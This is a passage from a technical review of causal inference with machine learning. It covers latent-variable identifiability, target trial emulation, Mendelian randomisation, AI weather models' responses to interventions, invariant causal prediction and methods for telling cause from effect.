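The inputs discussed so far have had known meanings. Inside a network, researchers have to find the variables first, and the data may not determine what those variables are. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) that, without extra structure, an algorithm cannot recover the hidden variables behind a dataset from unlabelled examples alone.

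Two models can reproduce the same data equally well even if only one of them uses the real causes as its internal variables. Suppose two independent variables, the loudness of speech and the loudness of music, generate a set of recordings, and both follow the same bell curve around an average of zero. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model could use the sum and the difference as its internal variables, convert them back to speech and music in its last layers, and reproduce the recordings exactly as well as a model that used speech and music throughout. But raising the sum in the first model would make both speech and music louder. A researcher who took the sum for a real cause would wrongly conclude that a single variable in the world controls the loudness of both.

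Sparse autoencoders remove some of this ambiguity because they are trained to produce descriptions in which few entries are active. But Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse dictionaries can score about equally well, and that low error does not show which one matches the underlying variables.

Causal representation learning studies what extra information would identify the right variables. In the example, pairs of recordings in which only one source has changed would help. If only the music gets louder, a model that uses speech and music has to change one variable, while a model that uses their sum and difference has to change both. Preferring the model that changes fewer variables picks out the right ones, but leaves open their order and scale. An experimenter can create such pairs by intervening, and they may also arise naturally as conditions vary over time or between places.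 Further assumptions, such as that the variables are independent, can also narrow the options.

Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which apply this idea to language models using pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together across the pairs, the method cannot separate them, no matter how many pairs it is trained on.

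Finding the right variables does not show how they affect one another, as with the two genes in worlds A, B and C. Causal representation learning typically needs data from several interventions on the hidden variables to recover both the variables and the causal links between them. A later section describes tests of whether features in models of single cells correspond to gene regulation.

### Whether a predictive model can explain the world

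Philosophers of science disagree about how much readouts can help explain nature. Freiesleben argues in a doctoral dissertation that explanations in this field are either associative or causal, and that they concern either the model or the phenomenon it models. A probe supports an associative claim about the model, and patching supports a causal one. Partial dependence can support a causal claim about the phenomenon, but only under the back-door assumptions.

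Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, accepts that machine learning can produce causal explanations when researchers build it for causal inference and supply the necessary assumptions. He is more doubtful about ordinary predictive models, though one promising technique extracts causal equations from them. Researchers hypothesise a small set of equations, match each variable to a part of the network, intervene on both, and check whether the effects agree. Buijsman describes an application to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the task of determining whether a price fell between two limits. Equations with at most two intermediate variables matched the model's behaviour in 85% of test cases.

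The result describes what Alpaca does. Buijsman warns that equations extracted in this way from a pneumonia model would still imply that asthma lowers the risk of death. Equations from a climate model could violate the conservation of energy, as some networks trained on climate data do. Adding more input variables might reduce the errors but would not remove them, because a predictive model does not model how its inputs affect each other. He regards extracted equations as candidate explanations that researchers can test by intervening.

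Boge and Mosig (2025) are more hopeful in *Put it to the Test*. They distinguish a narrow sense of explainable AI, which concerns how a model works, from a broad sense, which concerns what its success reveals about the data. They illustrate the broad sense with a technique from particle physics. Physicists removed information about certain physical quantities from the data on which a network had learned to separate signals from background noise, and its performance collapsed. The network had evidently relied on those quantities, but the test did not show how it computed or stored them. By itself, this result shows only that the quantities help distinguish signals from noise. The physicists knew which quantities to remove because they already had a theory.

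Boge and Mosig hold that such findings can contribute to scientific understanding if researchers treat them as testable hypotheses. They use scurvy to show why explanation matters. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Only the discovery of vitamin C explained the failures. Lind's evidence came from an intervention, which is stronger evidence of causation than a readout from observational data, but the navy still could not tell when the remedy would fail.

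According to Boge and Mosig, the philosopher Emily Sullivan holds that a lack of evidence linking a model to its target limits understanding more than the model's opacity does. They reply that AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes very accurately, has plenty of such evidence but still does not explain why proteins fold as they do. The asthma case gives Sullivan's view some support, though, because Caruana's additive model was completely transparent and still a poor guide to where to treat patients.

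Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which chess grandmasters improved after learning concepts that researchers had extracted from the internals of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero chose its own moves, so its training data recorded the results of interventions. The grandmasters could also try out each idea at the board.

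## When does data collected without experiments contain information about interventions?

Passive records, unlike AlphaZero's games, contain information about interventions only when combined with some fact about how the records arose. Analysts mostly rely on one of four such facts: the records include every confounder, the cause was assigned by chance, the records follow a system's complete state through time, or conditions changed while the records were being collected.

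### Recording every confounder

When the records include every confounder, adjusting for them gives the effect of an action, as it did for aspirin. *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions* notes that matching and regression depend on analysts knowing the full set of confounders and measuring them validly. Analysts can't confirm this from the records, because when U is unrecorded, the records from world B look exactly like those from world A.

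Conclusions about interventions are most reliable when analysts know the rule that assigned the treatment. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a casino that targeted promotions based on customers' past gambling. Researchers who knew this policy used it to estimate how different customers responded. A field experiment then showed that targeting based partly on these estimates earned more than the alternatives.

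Facebook's rule for showing adverts is much harder to reconstruct. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether detailed data about users could make up for this, using 663 randomised experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users. In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group did not receive the campaign, which gave a trustworthy estimate of its effect. The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to recover the same effect from the remaining users, 77% of whom had seen the advert. They adjusted for more than 5,000 user features, including interests, recent activity and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond.

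They tried two methods, both built on deep neural networks. Matching estimates each user's probability of seeing the advert, then compares people who saw it with people who had a similar probability but did not. Double machine learning predicts both exposure and outcome from the features, then relates the parts that the predictions missed. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which a campaign raised each outcome:

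| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors in the estimates more to the data than to the models. Whether a user sees an advert depends on an auction held at that moment, and platforms don't usually keep the details of each auction. The estimates were closer to the experimental results for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser already.

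Drug studies based on insurance records have done better. The RCT-DUPLICATE project imitated 32 drug trials relevant to regulators. According to *Design differences explain variation in results*, the project used three American databases, one of them from Medicare, and chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria could be measured in insurance claims. In this approach, called target trial emulation, analysts write down a trial's protocol and apply it to the records, so that the comparison includes the same kinds of patients and follow-up starts at the same point for both treatments. They then adjust for the remaining differences between the two groups. The emulated effects had a correlation of 0.82 with the trial results, where 1 is perfect.

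Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 pairs of trials and their emulations from 49 studies, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the trial and emulation results was 0.58, and in 79% of pairs the gap between them was no larger than chance could explain. Among the 62 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial's design closely, these figures rose to 0.83 and 87%. On average the emulations were hardly biased in either direction, so the errors mostly concern individual drugs. The 32 trials in RCT-DUPLICATE were picked because they looked feasible to imitate. A later analysis of 29 of them, which Wang and colleagues summarise, traced much of the disagreement to trials in which treatment began in hospital, which claims data do not show, patients stopped an existing treatment on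 entering the trial, or the drug took a long time to work.

The better results are probably due partly to the choice of comparison. In 71% of the 106 pairs, the emulation compared the drug with the same active alternative as the trial, or a similar one. Patients with the same illness who receive different drugs may differ little otherwise, whereas Facebook picks out people who are likely to respond. Much of the success therefore came from decisions about whom to compare and when to start the comparison. A network trained to predict every entry in the same insurance records would not make these decisions by itself, so anyone reading it would have to build them into the queries.

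### When chance assigns the cause

Sometimes chance assigns people to groups, much as a randomised trial would. At conception, each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random. Epidemiologists use this in Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who inherited different variants. For example, some people carry a variant that makes alcohol unpleasant, so they drink less for reasons unrelated to their circumstances.

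Suppose that half of a population carries such a variant and half of each group is under stress, which nobody recorded. Each daily drink raises blood pressure by 2 points, stress raises it by 8, and people under stress have one more drink a day. These invented figures give four groups of equal size:

| | Drinks a day | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Variant, no stress | 0 | 120 |
| Variant, stress | 1 | 130 |
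| No variant, no stress | 1 | 122 |
| No variant, stress | 2 | 132 |

In the records, blood pressure averages 120 for people who don't drink, 126 for those who have one drink and 132 for those who have two. Each drink seems to add 6 points, three times the true effect, because people who drink more are more often under stress.

Comparing people by variant avoids the problem, since the variant has nothing to do with stress. Carriers average 0.5 drinks and a pressure of 125, and the others average 1.5 drinks and 127. Dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in exposure gives the ratio estimate:

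(127 − 125) / (1.5 − 0.5) = 2 points per drink.

The variant is an instrumental variable, which must affect the exposure, share no cause with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the exposure. The records can confirm the first condition, but checking the other two depends largely on outside knowledge. The second can fail if the variant is more common in a population that also eats differently. The third would fail if the variant also raised blood pressure by 1 point through some other route, in which case carriers would average 126 and the estimate would fall to 1. Such errors are much larger when the instrument is weak. If the variant changed drinking by only a tenth of a drink, the same 1-point side effect would give an estimate of −8, as if alcohol lowered blood pressure. Using the ratio also means assuming that every drink has the same effect. The ratio reflects a lifelong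 difference in drinking, so it may not match the effect of cutting down at 60.

Adding the variant as an input to a neural network trained on these records would not give the right answer. Within either group, people who have one more drink have a pressure 10 points higher. A partial dependence plot that holds the variant fixed would therefore show 10 points per drink, which is further from the truth than the 6 it would show without the variant. The number of drinks is a collider of the variant and stress, so among people who have one drink a day, the carriers are the ones under stress. The correct figure of 2 can be calculated from the records, or from a network that has learned how drinking and blood pressure each vary with the variant, but the reader has to know which input is the instrument.

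Chance also affects who sees advertising. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* notes that a local team's success affects how many people in its area see Super Bowl adverts, which advertisers plan nationally many months in advance. The team's success could therefore serve as an instrument for exposure to the adverts, but the estimated effect would be biased if fans of a winning team also bought more of the advertised snacks to celebrate.

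### Time order and a complete record

Events cannot cause earlier events, so time order rules out some explanations for a correlation, but it does not rule out common causes. A falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it, because low air pressure causes both. Analysts can remove this confounding if the records include the air pressure.

The same holds for a whole system if each record includes everything that influences the system's next state. The rest of the current state then blocks every back-door path between one variable and the future. A model that has learned how each state leads to the next will also predict what happens after someone changes a variable, provided the data include states like the one the change produces. In the barometer example, the data would need to include records in which the instrument was faulty.

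Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, tested this on a simplified system that mimics the mathematical structure of large climate models. An emulator is a fast model trained to imitate a slower simulation or a set of observations. Falasca judges emulators by how they respond to a small push. If the push changes variable j at time 0, the response of variable k is

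R(t) = (average of k at time t with the push − average without it) / size of the push.

These responses describe interventions, and together they predict the effect of any small outside force. Neural emulators trained on a very long simulation reproduced the responses when the records contained every variable. When some variables were missing, success depended on which ones the researcher had kept and how the emulator represented the rest.

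Falasca also describes a failure in ACE2, a full-scale climate emulator trained on records of past weather. When other researchers warmed patches of the sea surface in the emulator, it gave the wrong size for the resulting changes in the balance of radiation between Earth and space. Falasca warns more generally that reproducing the normal climate well does not ensure accurate responses.

### AI weather models

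Weather forecasting has a nearly complete record. The current state of the atmosphere largely determines its state a few hours later, and about 40 years of global data are available. Nobody chooses the weather for its expected consequences, the way doctors choose treatments. The data also incorporate some physics. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI weather models train on reanalyses, which forecasters produce by combining observations with a physics-based model.

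Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, examined how one of these models, Pangu-Weather, responds to disturbances unlike its training data. They held an average atmosphere steady and added a local change. They expected each change to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in the training forbids this, but that did not happen.

In one experiment, the pressure field was lowered at a single height over the Pacific and the air was left at rest. Over six hours, the wind blew into the low, turned clockwise and ended up nearly parallel to the pressure contours, as the Earth's rotation requires. In another, a weak low in the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if it was at least about 5 hectopascals deep, and it decayed when all moisture was removed from the air. Steady heating in the tropics produced waves that spread towards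 the poles in a pattern known from theory.

Hakim and Masanam judged these results against published theory and observations, and did not run a physics-based model for comparison. A model can match the general pattern without getting the effects accurately, and other AI models may not match even the pattern. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which researchers corrected one variable partway through a 60-day forecast to see whether the others improved as real physics would require. Two of the four models, both general-purpose, spread the correction to the other variables sensibly. A model based on a graph network struggled, and became unstable in one setting.

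A model's responses can also be wrong when a disturbance is stronger than any in the records. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained versions of the FourCastNet model without any samples containing strong tropical cyclones, roughly Category 3 and above, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms. The forecast pressures barely went below 980 hectopascals, although the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken. It forecast ordinary weather as well as the model trained on all the data, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem. Removing the same number of samples at random, while keeping the strong storms, did not make the forecasts worse.

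Versions of the model trained without strong storms from one ocean basin could still forecast some of those storms, because their training data included similar storms in other basins. Training on powerful storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because those storms draw their energy from a different process. Even the model trained on all the data did not maintain a basic balance between wind and pressure near the centre of cyclones.

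More recent models forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by more near cyclones than across the globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, trained on both a cyclone database and general weather data, predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models. These results are consistent with those of Sun and colleagues, whose model failed on a kind of storm missing from its training data.

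Researchers have also begun to use AI weather models to study what would have happened if past weather had started differently. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Some of these changes sent the simulated storm west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had moved in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Nobody can repeat the experiment on the real atmosphere, and Sun and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about simulated storms stronger than the recorded ones.

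Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models do not learn the direction of time from their training data. They trained a network on the usual data with the inputs and outputs swapped, so that it predicted yesterday's weather from today's. It was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, while the same kind of network trained forwards was skilful up to 9.1 days ahead. Skilful backward prediction should be practically impossible, because small errors grow rapidly when physical equations are run backwards. Changing today's weather in the backward network changes its output for yesterday, although no real intervention today could change yesterday's weather. The correct direction comes from the developers, who choose which state to use as the input.

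The models also respond wrongly to very small disturbances. Tiny changes grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models (the butterfly effect), but they grow slowly in the AI models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found a similar weakness in four recent models.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the backward skill and the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but could also run backwards. A network trained on all the variables at short intervals behaved much more like the true system in both respects, but its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error. Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that steps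 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that steps one hour at a time responded more realistically to small disturbances but was skilful for only 2 days. The most accurate forecaster may therefore not be the best model for studying interventions.

Examining the weather model's internals doesn't settle the question either. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, applied a sparse autoencoder to GraphCast and found a feature tied to its computational grid. The feature has no conventional physical meaning, yet removing it made the global forecasts worse.

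### Changes in conditions

Records often combine data from different conditions, such as before and after a hospital changes its policy, or from several batches of a laboratory's cells. Each change in conditions resembles an intervention, and it can be informative even if nobody knows what it altered.

Invariant causal prediction, introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), relies on the fact that the relation between an outcome Y and its direct causes stays the same when something other than Y changes. Relations between Y and its effects usually change.

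1. Divide the data into environments, such as before and after a policy change.
2. For every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether the relation between that set and Y is the same in all environments.
3. Discard the sets that fail.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

Suppose that researchers treat a second batch of cells in worlds A, B and C with a chemical. Unknown to them, it switches gene X on in half of the cells where X would otherwise be off. X is now active in 75% of cells instead of 50%, with these results:

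| | World A, untreated → treated | Worlds B and C, untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| Y active in all cells | 50% → 65% | 50% → 50% |
| Y active where X is active | 80% → 80% | 80% → 60% |
| Y active where X is inactive | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% |

In world A, the empty set fails because the overall share of cells with Y active has changed, while the set containing X passes, so the method reports X as a cause of Y. In worlds B and C, the empty set passes and the set containing X fails, so the method reports no cause of Y. It cannot tell B from C, but it does not report a false cause in either.

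Peters and colleagues prove that if analysts accept a 5% error rate in the tests, the chance of reporting any variable that is not a direct cause is at most 5%. The proof assumes that no environment changes Y directly and that no hidden confounder affects both Y and its causes. When these assumptions fail, the method often reports nothing, because no set passes. The guarantee holds even if the analysts group the environments badly, though they will then find fewer causes. With a single environment, the empty set always passes and the method finds no causes. Testing every set is slow, since each additional variable doubles the number of sets.

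Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The method can be used without knowing which gene each strain lacked. The researchers checked each prediction against a strain that lacked the supposed cause and had been held out of the analysis. Six of the eight predictions were correct, compared with 9.2% for guessing. With a looser check on how well the models fitted, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

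Other methods also try to work out what each environment changed. One by Eaton and Murphy (2007), cited by Peters and colleagues, adds the interventions to the causal graph as extra variables with unknown effects. In the example, the chemical would be such a variable. In world A, a single arrow from the chemical to X explains the results. If Y caused X instead, the chemical would have to alter both genes separately to produce the same figures, so a method that prefers fewer changes would choose the right graph.

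The chemical also acts as an instrument. In world A the ratio estimate is (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is the true difference between setting X to 1 and setting it to 0. In worlds B and C the estimate is 0, which is also correct.

### What remains without the labels

All of this depends on knowing which records came from which environment, and developers who train a network on pooled data often leave out that information. If they mix the two batches from world C in equal numbers, X is active in 62.5% of cells, and Y is active in 68% of the cells where X is active and 20% of those where it is not. A system in which X causes Y with these probabilities would produce the same table. A network trained on the two genes alone would therefore lack the evidence that distinguished the worlds.

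The evidence may remain if the network has other inputs. The chemical may affect a third gene, or the records may be dated, so that the network can tell the batches apart and learn a separate relation for each. A researcher could then query it for each batch and compare the answers. Peters and colleagues show that splitting data this way is valid if Y doesn't influence the variable used to split them. They split records of 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college. Their method identified test scores and having a father without a degree as causes of whether pupils earned a degree, though there was no experiment to check this. Grouping cells by their overall gene activity would break the rule, because Y and its effects would help determine the groups.

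Mixing observational and interventional data can also create irregularities in the noise that help identify causes. Peters and colleagues tested several methods on such mixtures in simulations of 100 kinds of linear system. LiNGAM, which relies on these irregularities and ran without labels showing which data came from interventions, had the highest rate of finding the exact set of causes in 54 of the 100 kinds, compared with 23 for invariant causal prediction. But invariant causal prediction kept its rate of naming false causes within its 5% limit, while every other method named a false cause at least 40% of the time in some kinds of system.

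## Can data show which of two variables is the cause?

Invariant causal prediction needs records from at least two sets of conditions, and often there is only one. If those records cover only two variables, X and Y, independences can't show the direction either, because X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent. Any clue must then lie in the shape of the data. The table that worlds A and C share contains no clue. It stays the same when X and Y swap places, so any method must rate the two directions equally. But many datasets are asymmetric, and some methods infer the direction from that. Most of these methods assume that one variable causes the other, with no hidden common cause, selection effect or feedback, which rules out world B.

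### Independent mechanisms

The altitude of a weather station affects its average temperature. If meteorologists built more stations in the mountains, the distribution of altitudes would change, but the physics that makes high places colder would not. More generally, according to the principle of independent mechanisms, the distribution of a cause, P(cause), contains no information about how the effect arises from it, P(effect | cause), and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the transcripts of their genes. The basic splicing machinery may work the same way in different species even though their genomes differ.

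The principle usually fails in the backward direction. In world A, the chemical from the previous section switched X on in more cells. Y depended on X exactly as before, so Y was active in more cells too. The share of cells with X active rose from 80% to 92% among those with Y active, and from 20% to 43% among those with Y inactive. Both P(Y) and P(X | Y) changed because both depend on P(X).

The principle is an assumption and can be wrong. A teacher who knows her pupils may adjust her questions to the answers she expects, so the questions carry information about how the pupils answer. In biology, cause and mechanism may also have evolved together.

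### Causal and anticausal learning

Schölkopf and colleagues drew a conclusion about semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples (inputs with known outputs) and many unlabelled inputs. The goal is to estimate P(Y | X), but the unlabelled inputs provide information only about P(X).

Predicting an effect Y from its cause X is called causal learning. Here P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so unlabelled inputs should not help. For example, if researchers want to predict recovery from the dose of a drug, extra records that give only the dose would show what doctors prescribe, but not how patients respond.

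Predicting a cause from its effect is called anticausal learning. The mechanism is now P(X | Y), and the other quantities follow from it:

P(X) = Σ P(X | Y=y) P(Y=y)

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

When Y causes X, P(X) and P(Y | X) both depend on P(X | Y) and P(Y), so better knowledge of P(X) can narrow down P(Y | X). For example, suppose a disease raises the level of some substance in the blood from about 2 to about 8. Measurements from 1,000 people who haven't been tested for the disease would form two clusters, and testing one person from each would be enough to show which cluster probably has the disease. Recognising handwritten digits is also anticausal (it predicts a cause from its effect), since the writer's intention to draw a 7 causes the image. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) notes that P(X) can share information with P(Y |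 X) in this setting, and in some cases provably does. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), this fits the assumptions commonly used to justify learning from unlabelled data, such as that points in one cluster have the same label.

To test the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction. In a study of regression, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets. Chance alone would produce a result this consistent about 1.6% of the time. Unlabelled data usually helped little on the nine causal datasets. Two studies of classification found a similar pattern but included only four causal datasets in total. The sorting was subjective, and the anticausal group also included datasets where a hidden common cause might link input and output. A benefit from unlabelled data is therefore evidence against a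 purely causal relation from X to Y, but it does not show that Y causes X.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) examines the same question in language data, where the text that came first is usually the cause. An English sentence causes its Spanish translation, because a different sentence would have led to a different translation, while changing the translation would not change the original. Working out a reviewer's opinion from the review is anticausal, because the opinion is a cause of the review.

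In one experiment, the researchers enciphered English text by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then added errors to whichever text was meant to be the effect. Extra unlabelled text raised the score by 38 points out of 100 when the model predicted the cause, and by 2 to 4 points when it predicted the effect. The models that predicted the cause had more room to improve, since they started at about 8 points and those that predicted the effect started at 17 to 19.

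They also collected published results, in which semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 points on 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points on 50 anticausal ones. Adapting a model to a new kind of text showed the opposite pattern, with average gains of 5.18 points on 22 causal tasks and 1.26 on 11 anticausal ones. The principle predicts this too, because P(Y | X) should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes if X is the cause. But the individual gains varied widely, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias. Typical causal tasks, such as parsing and summarising, also differ from typical anticausal ones, such as classifying reviews, in ways other than causal direction.

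Another of their tests compared two orders of encoding the same data. If the principle holds, encoding the cause and then the effect given the cause should take no more bits than the reverse order, which may repeat information. The researchers used neural networks to estimate these lengths for six sets of translated sentences, and the causal order was shorter in five. For 81,000 English sentences and their Spanish translations, the causal order took 2,080 kilobits and the reverse took 2,427. The exception was French text translated into English, where the causal order took 759 kilobits and the reverse took 703. The researchers thought this might be due to the small dataset or to features that the two languages share.

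### Additive noise

The principle of independent mechanisms is too general to test on a single pair of variables without a way to measure the information the mechanisms share. Additive-noise methods assume, more specifically, that the effect equals some function of the cause, plus noise that is independent of the cause.

Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is X plus an independent coin flip worth 0 or 1. There are six equally likely combinations:

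| | Y=0 | Y=1 | Y=2 | Y=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X=0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| X=1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| X=2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the forward direction, Y minus X is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever X is, so the noise is independent of X. In the backward direction, X would have to equal some function of Y plus noise independent of Y, so its spread would be the same at every value of Y. But X is always 0 when Y is 0, and can be 0 or 1 when Y is 1. No function of Y can remove this difference in spread, so only the forward direction fits.

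Y could still be the cause. Someone could produce the same data by drawing Y with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, then choosing X according to the columns of the table. But this works only because those probabilities happen to match the mechanism. If Y took its four values equally often, X would be 0 in three eighths of cases, and Y would be 0 in two thirds of those. When X was 1, Y would still be 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the noise would depend on X. Inferring that X is the cause therefore relies again on the principle of independent mechanisms, which treats such a coincidence as unlikely.

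In one important case, both directions fit. Suppose X and the noise N are independent, each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + N. The best prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves an error of

X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2.

The covariance of this error with Y is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so X also equals a function of Y plus independent noise. The same is true for any linear relationship Y = aX + N, whatever the variances. The backward slope is then a·Var(X) / (a²·Var(X) + Var(N)), and the error is again independent of Y. Linear Gaussian data therefore cannot show which variable is the cause without a further assumption, such as that all the noise terms have equal variance.

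Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, review the theory and a procedure based on work by Hoyer and colleagues in 2009. Apart from special cases, at most one direction fits if the function is curved, or if it is straight but the cause or noise is not Gaussian. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a flexible curve that predicts Y from X, and another that predicts X from Y.
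2. Subtract the predictions from the true values to get the errors in each direction.
3. Measure how strongly the errors depend on the input.
4. Name as the cause the input of the direction with the weaker dependence.

Mooij and colleagues proved that, for certain curve-fitting methods and dependence measures, this procedure finds the right answer given enough data, if an additive-noise model fits in exactly one direction. They compare the two directions instead of setting a threshold for each because an imperfect curve can itself make the errors depend on the input.

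### Tests on real pairs

The standard test is the Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations, or people's ages and hourly wages. The direction of each pair is known from outside the data. Mooij and colleagues assembled 100 pairs from 37 datasets. One of the best methods they tested overall, the original additive-noise procedure, chose the right direction for 63% of the pairs, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that some methods can tell cause from effect, but statistically significant conclusions would need more pairs. A method can decline to answer when neither direction stands out. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) ranked 86 pairs by confidence and reported accuracy for different numbers of decisions, though accuracy is less certain when it is based on few pairs.

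Later methods relaxed the assumption about noise. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) allowed the size of the noise to vary with the cause, as it would if wages differed more among older workers than among younger ones. Its best method reached 82% on 99 pairs, and methods that allowed this variation did better than those restricted to additive noise. Since researchers have tested their methods on the same pairs for years, some of the improvement may come from choices that suit those pairs in particular.

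Many of the pairs also seem not to meet the usual assumptions. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) tested whether straight-line models could account for the 99 pairs. They were adequate for one group, adequate for a second only with a hidden common cause added, and inadequate for a third, which may need curved models. The collection also contains pairs for which people already know the answer, and a method's accuracy on these may not carry over to pairs of genes, where they don't. (A later section discusses language models asked about the same pairs, which can draw on the variables' names.)

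### Variable scale in simulated data

Researchers often test methods on simulated data because few real pairs have a known causal direction, but a simulation can reveal the direction by accident. Suppose X has variance 1, Z equals X plus independent noise of variance 1, and Y equals Z plus independent noise of variance 1. The variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives their causal order. With real data, the order could depend on the units, since recording Y in kilometres instead of metres would divide its variance by a million.

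In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed that in commonly simulated systems, variables later in the causal order tend to have higher variance. This explained the strong results of several methods that learn whole causal graphs, and a simple baseline that used the variances did equally well. When the researchers standardised the data, giving every variable the same variance, these methods failed to find the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class.

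Standardising does not remove every clue of this kind. In the example, the correlation between X and Z is 0.71 and the correlation between Z and Y is 0.82, because noise makes up a smaller share of Y's variance than of Z's. Reisach and colleagues found that simulations with steadily increasing variances also leave a distinct pattern in the covariances, which a method could use even after standardisation. High accuracy on simulated data is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on measurements of real systems.

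### Learning speed

When the data change, a model that follows the causal direction may need less retraining than one that follows the reverse direction. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, considered two variables with ten possible values each. One model learned P(A) and P(B | A), and the other learned P(B) and P(A | B). Each model has 99 probabilities to learn. Suppose that A causes B and something changes how often each value of A occurs. The causal model then has to relearn only the 9 probabilities in P(A), while the other model has to relearn all 99.

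Bengio and colleagues simulated 10,000 such changes. The two models predicted equally well before the change, but the causal model typically adapted faster after it. Its advantage was largest over the first 10 to 20 new examples and disappeared as more arrived. The clue to which variable is the cause therefore comes from the shift in conditions, as in invariant causal prediction, and a single fixed dataset would not provide it.

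Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the causal model does not always adapt faster than the anticausal one, because speed depends mainly on how far a model's parameters have to move. If each variable has K possible values, a change to the cause makes the anticausal model's parameters move at least K times as far as the causal model's, measured by squared distance. But if someone sets the effect directly, the two variables become independent, and both models have to relearn their conditional probabilities. The anticausal model's parameters can then have less far to move, and in simulations with 20 values per variable it adapted faster. The causal model still adapted faster on average over an equal mix of changes to the cause and to the effect.

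They also found that the direction could be inferred from a flaw in the simulations, because Bengio and colleagues had drawn their random probabilities in a way that tends to make the effect more evenly distributed than the cause. When the probabilities were drawn with a method that treats the variables symmetrically, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect.

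*Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) replaced adaptation speed with a quicker measure, the error on the changed data, but still assumed that the change does not affect P(B | A). *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that models divided into separate mechanisms adapted considerably faster than undivided ones, but the model with the correct causal structure adapted only slightly faster than the other divided ones. So fast adaptation may show that a model is modular without showing that its causal structure is correct.

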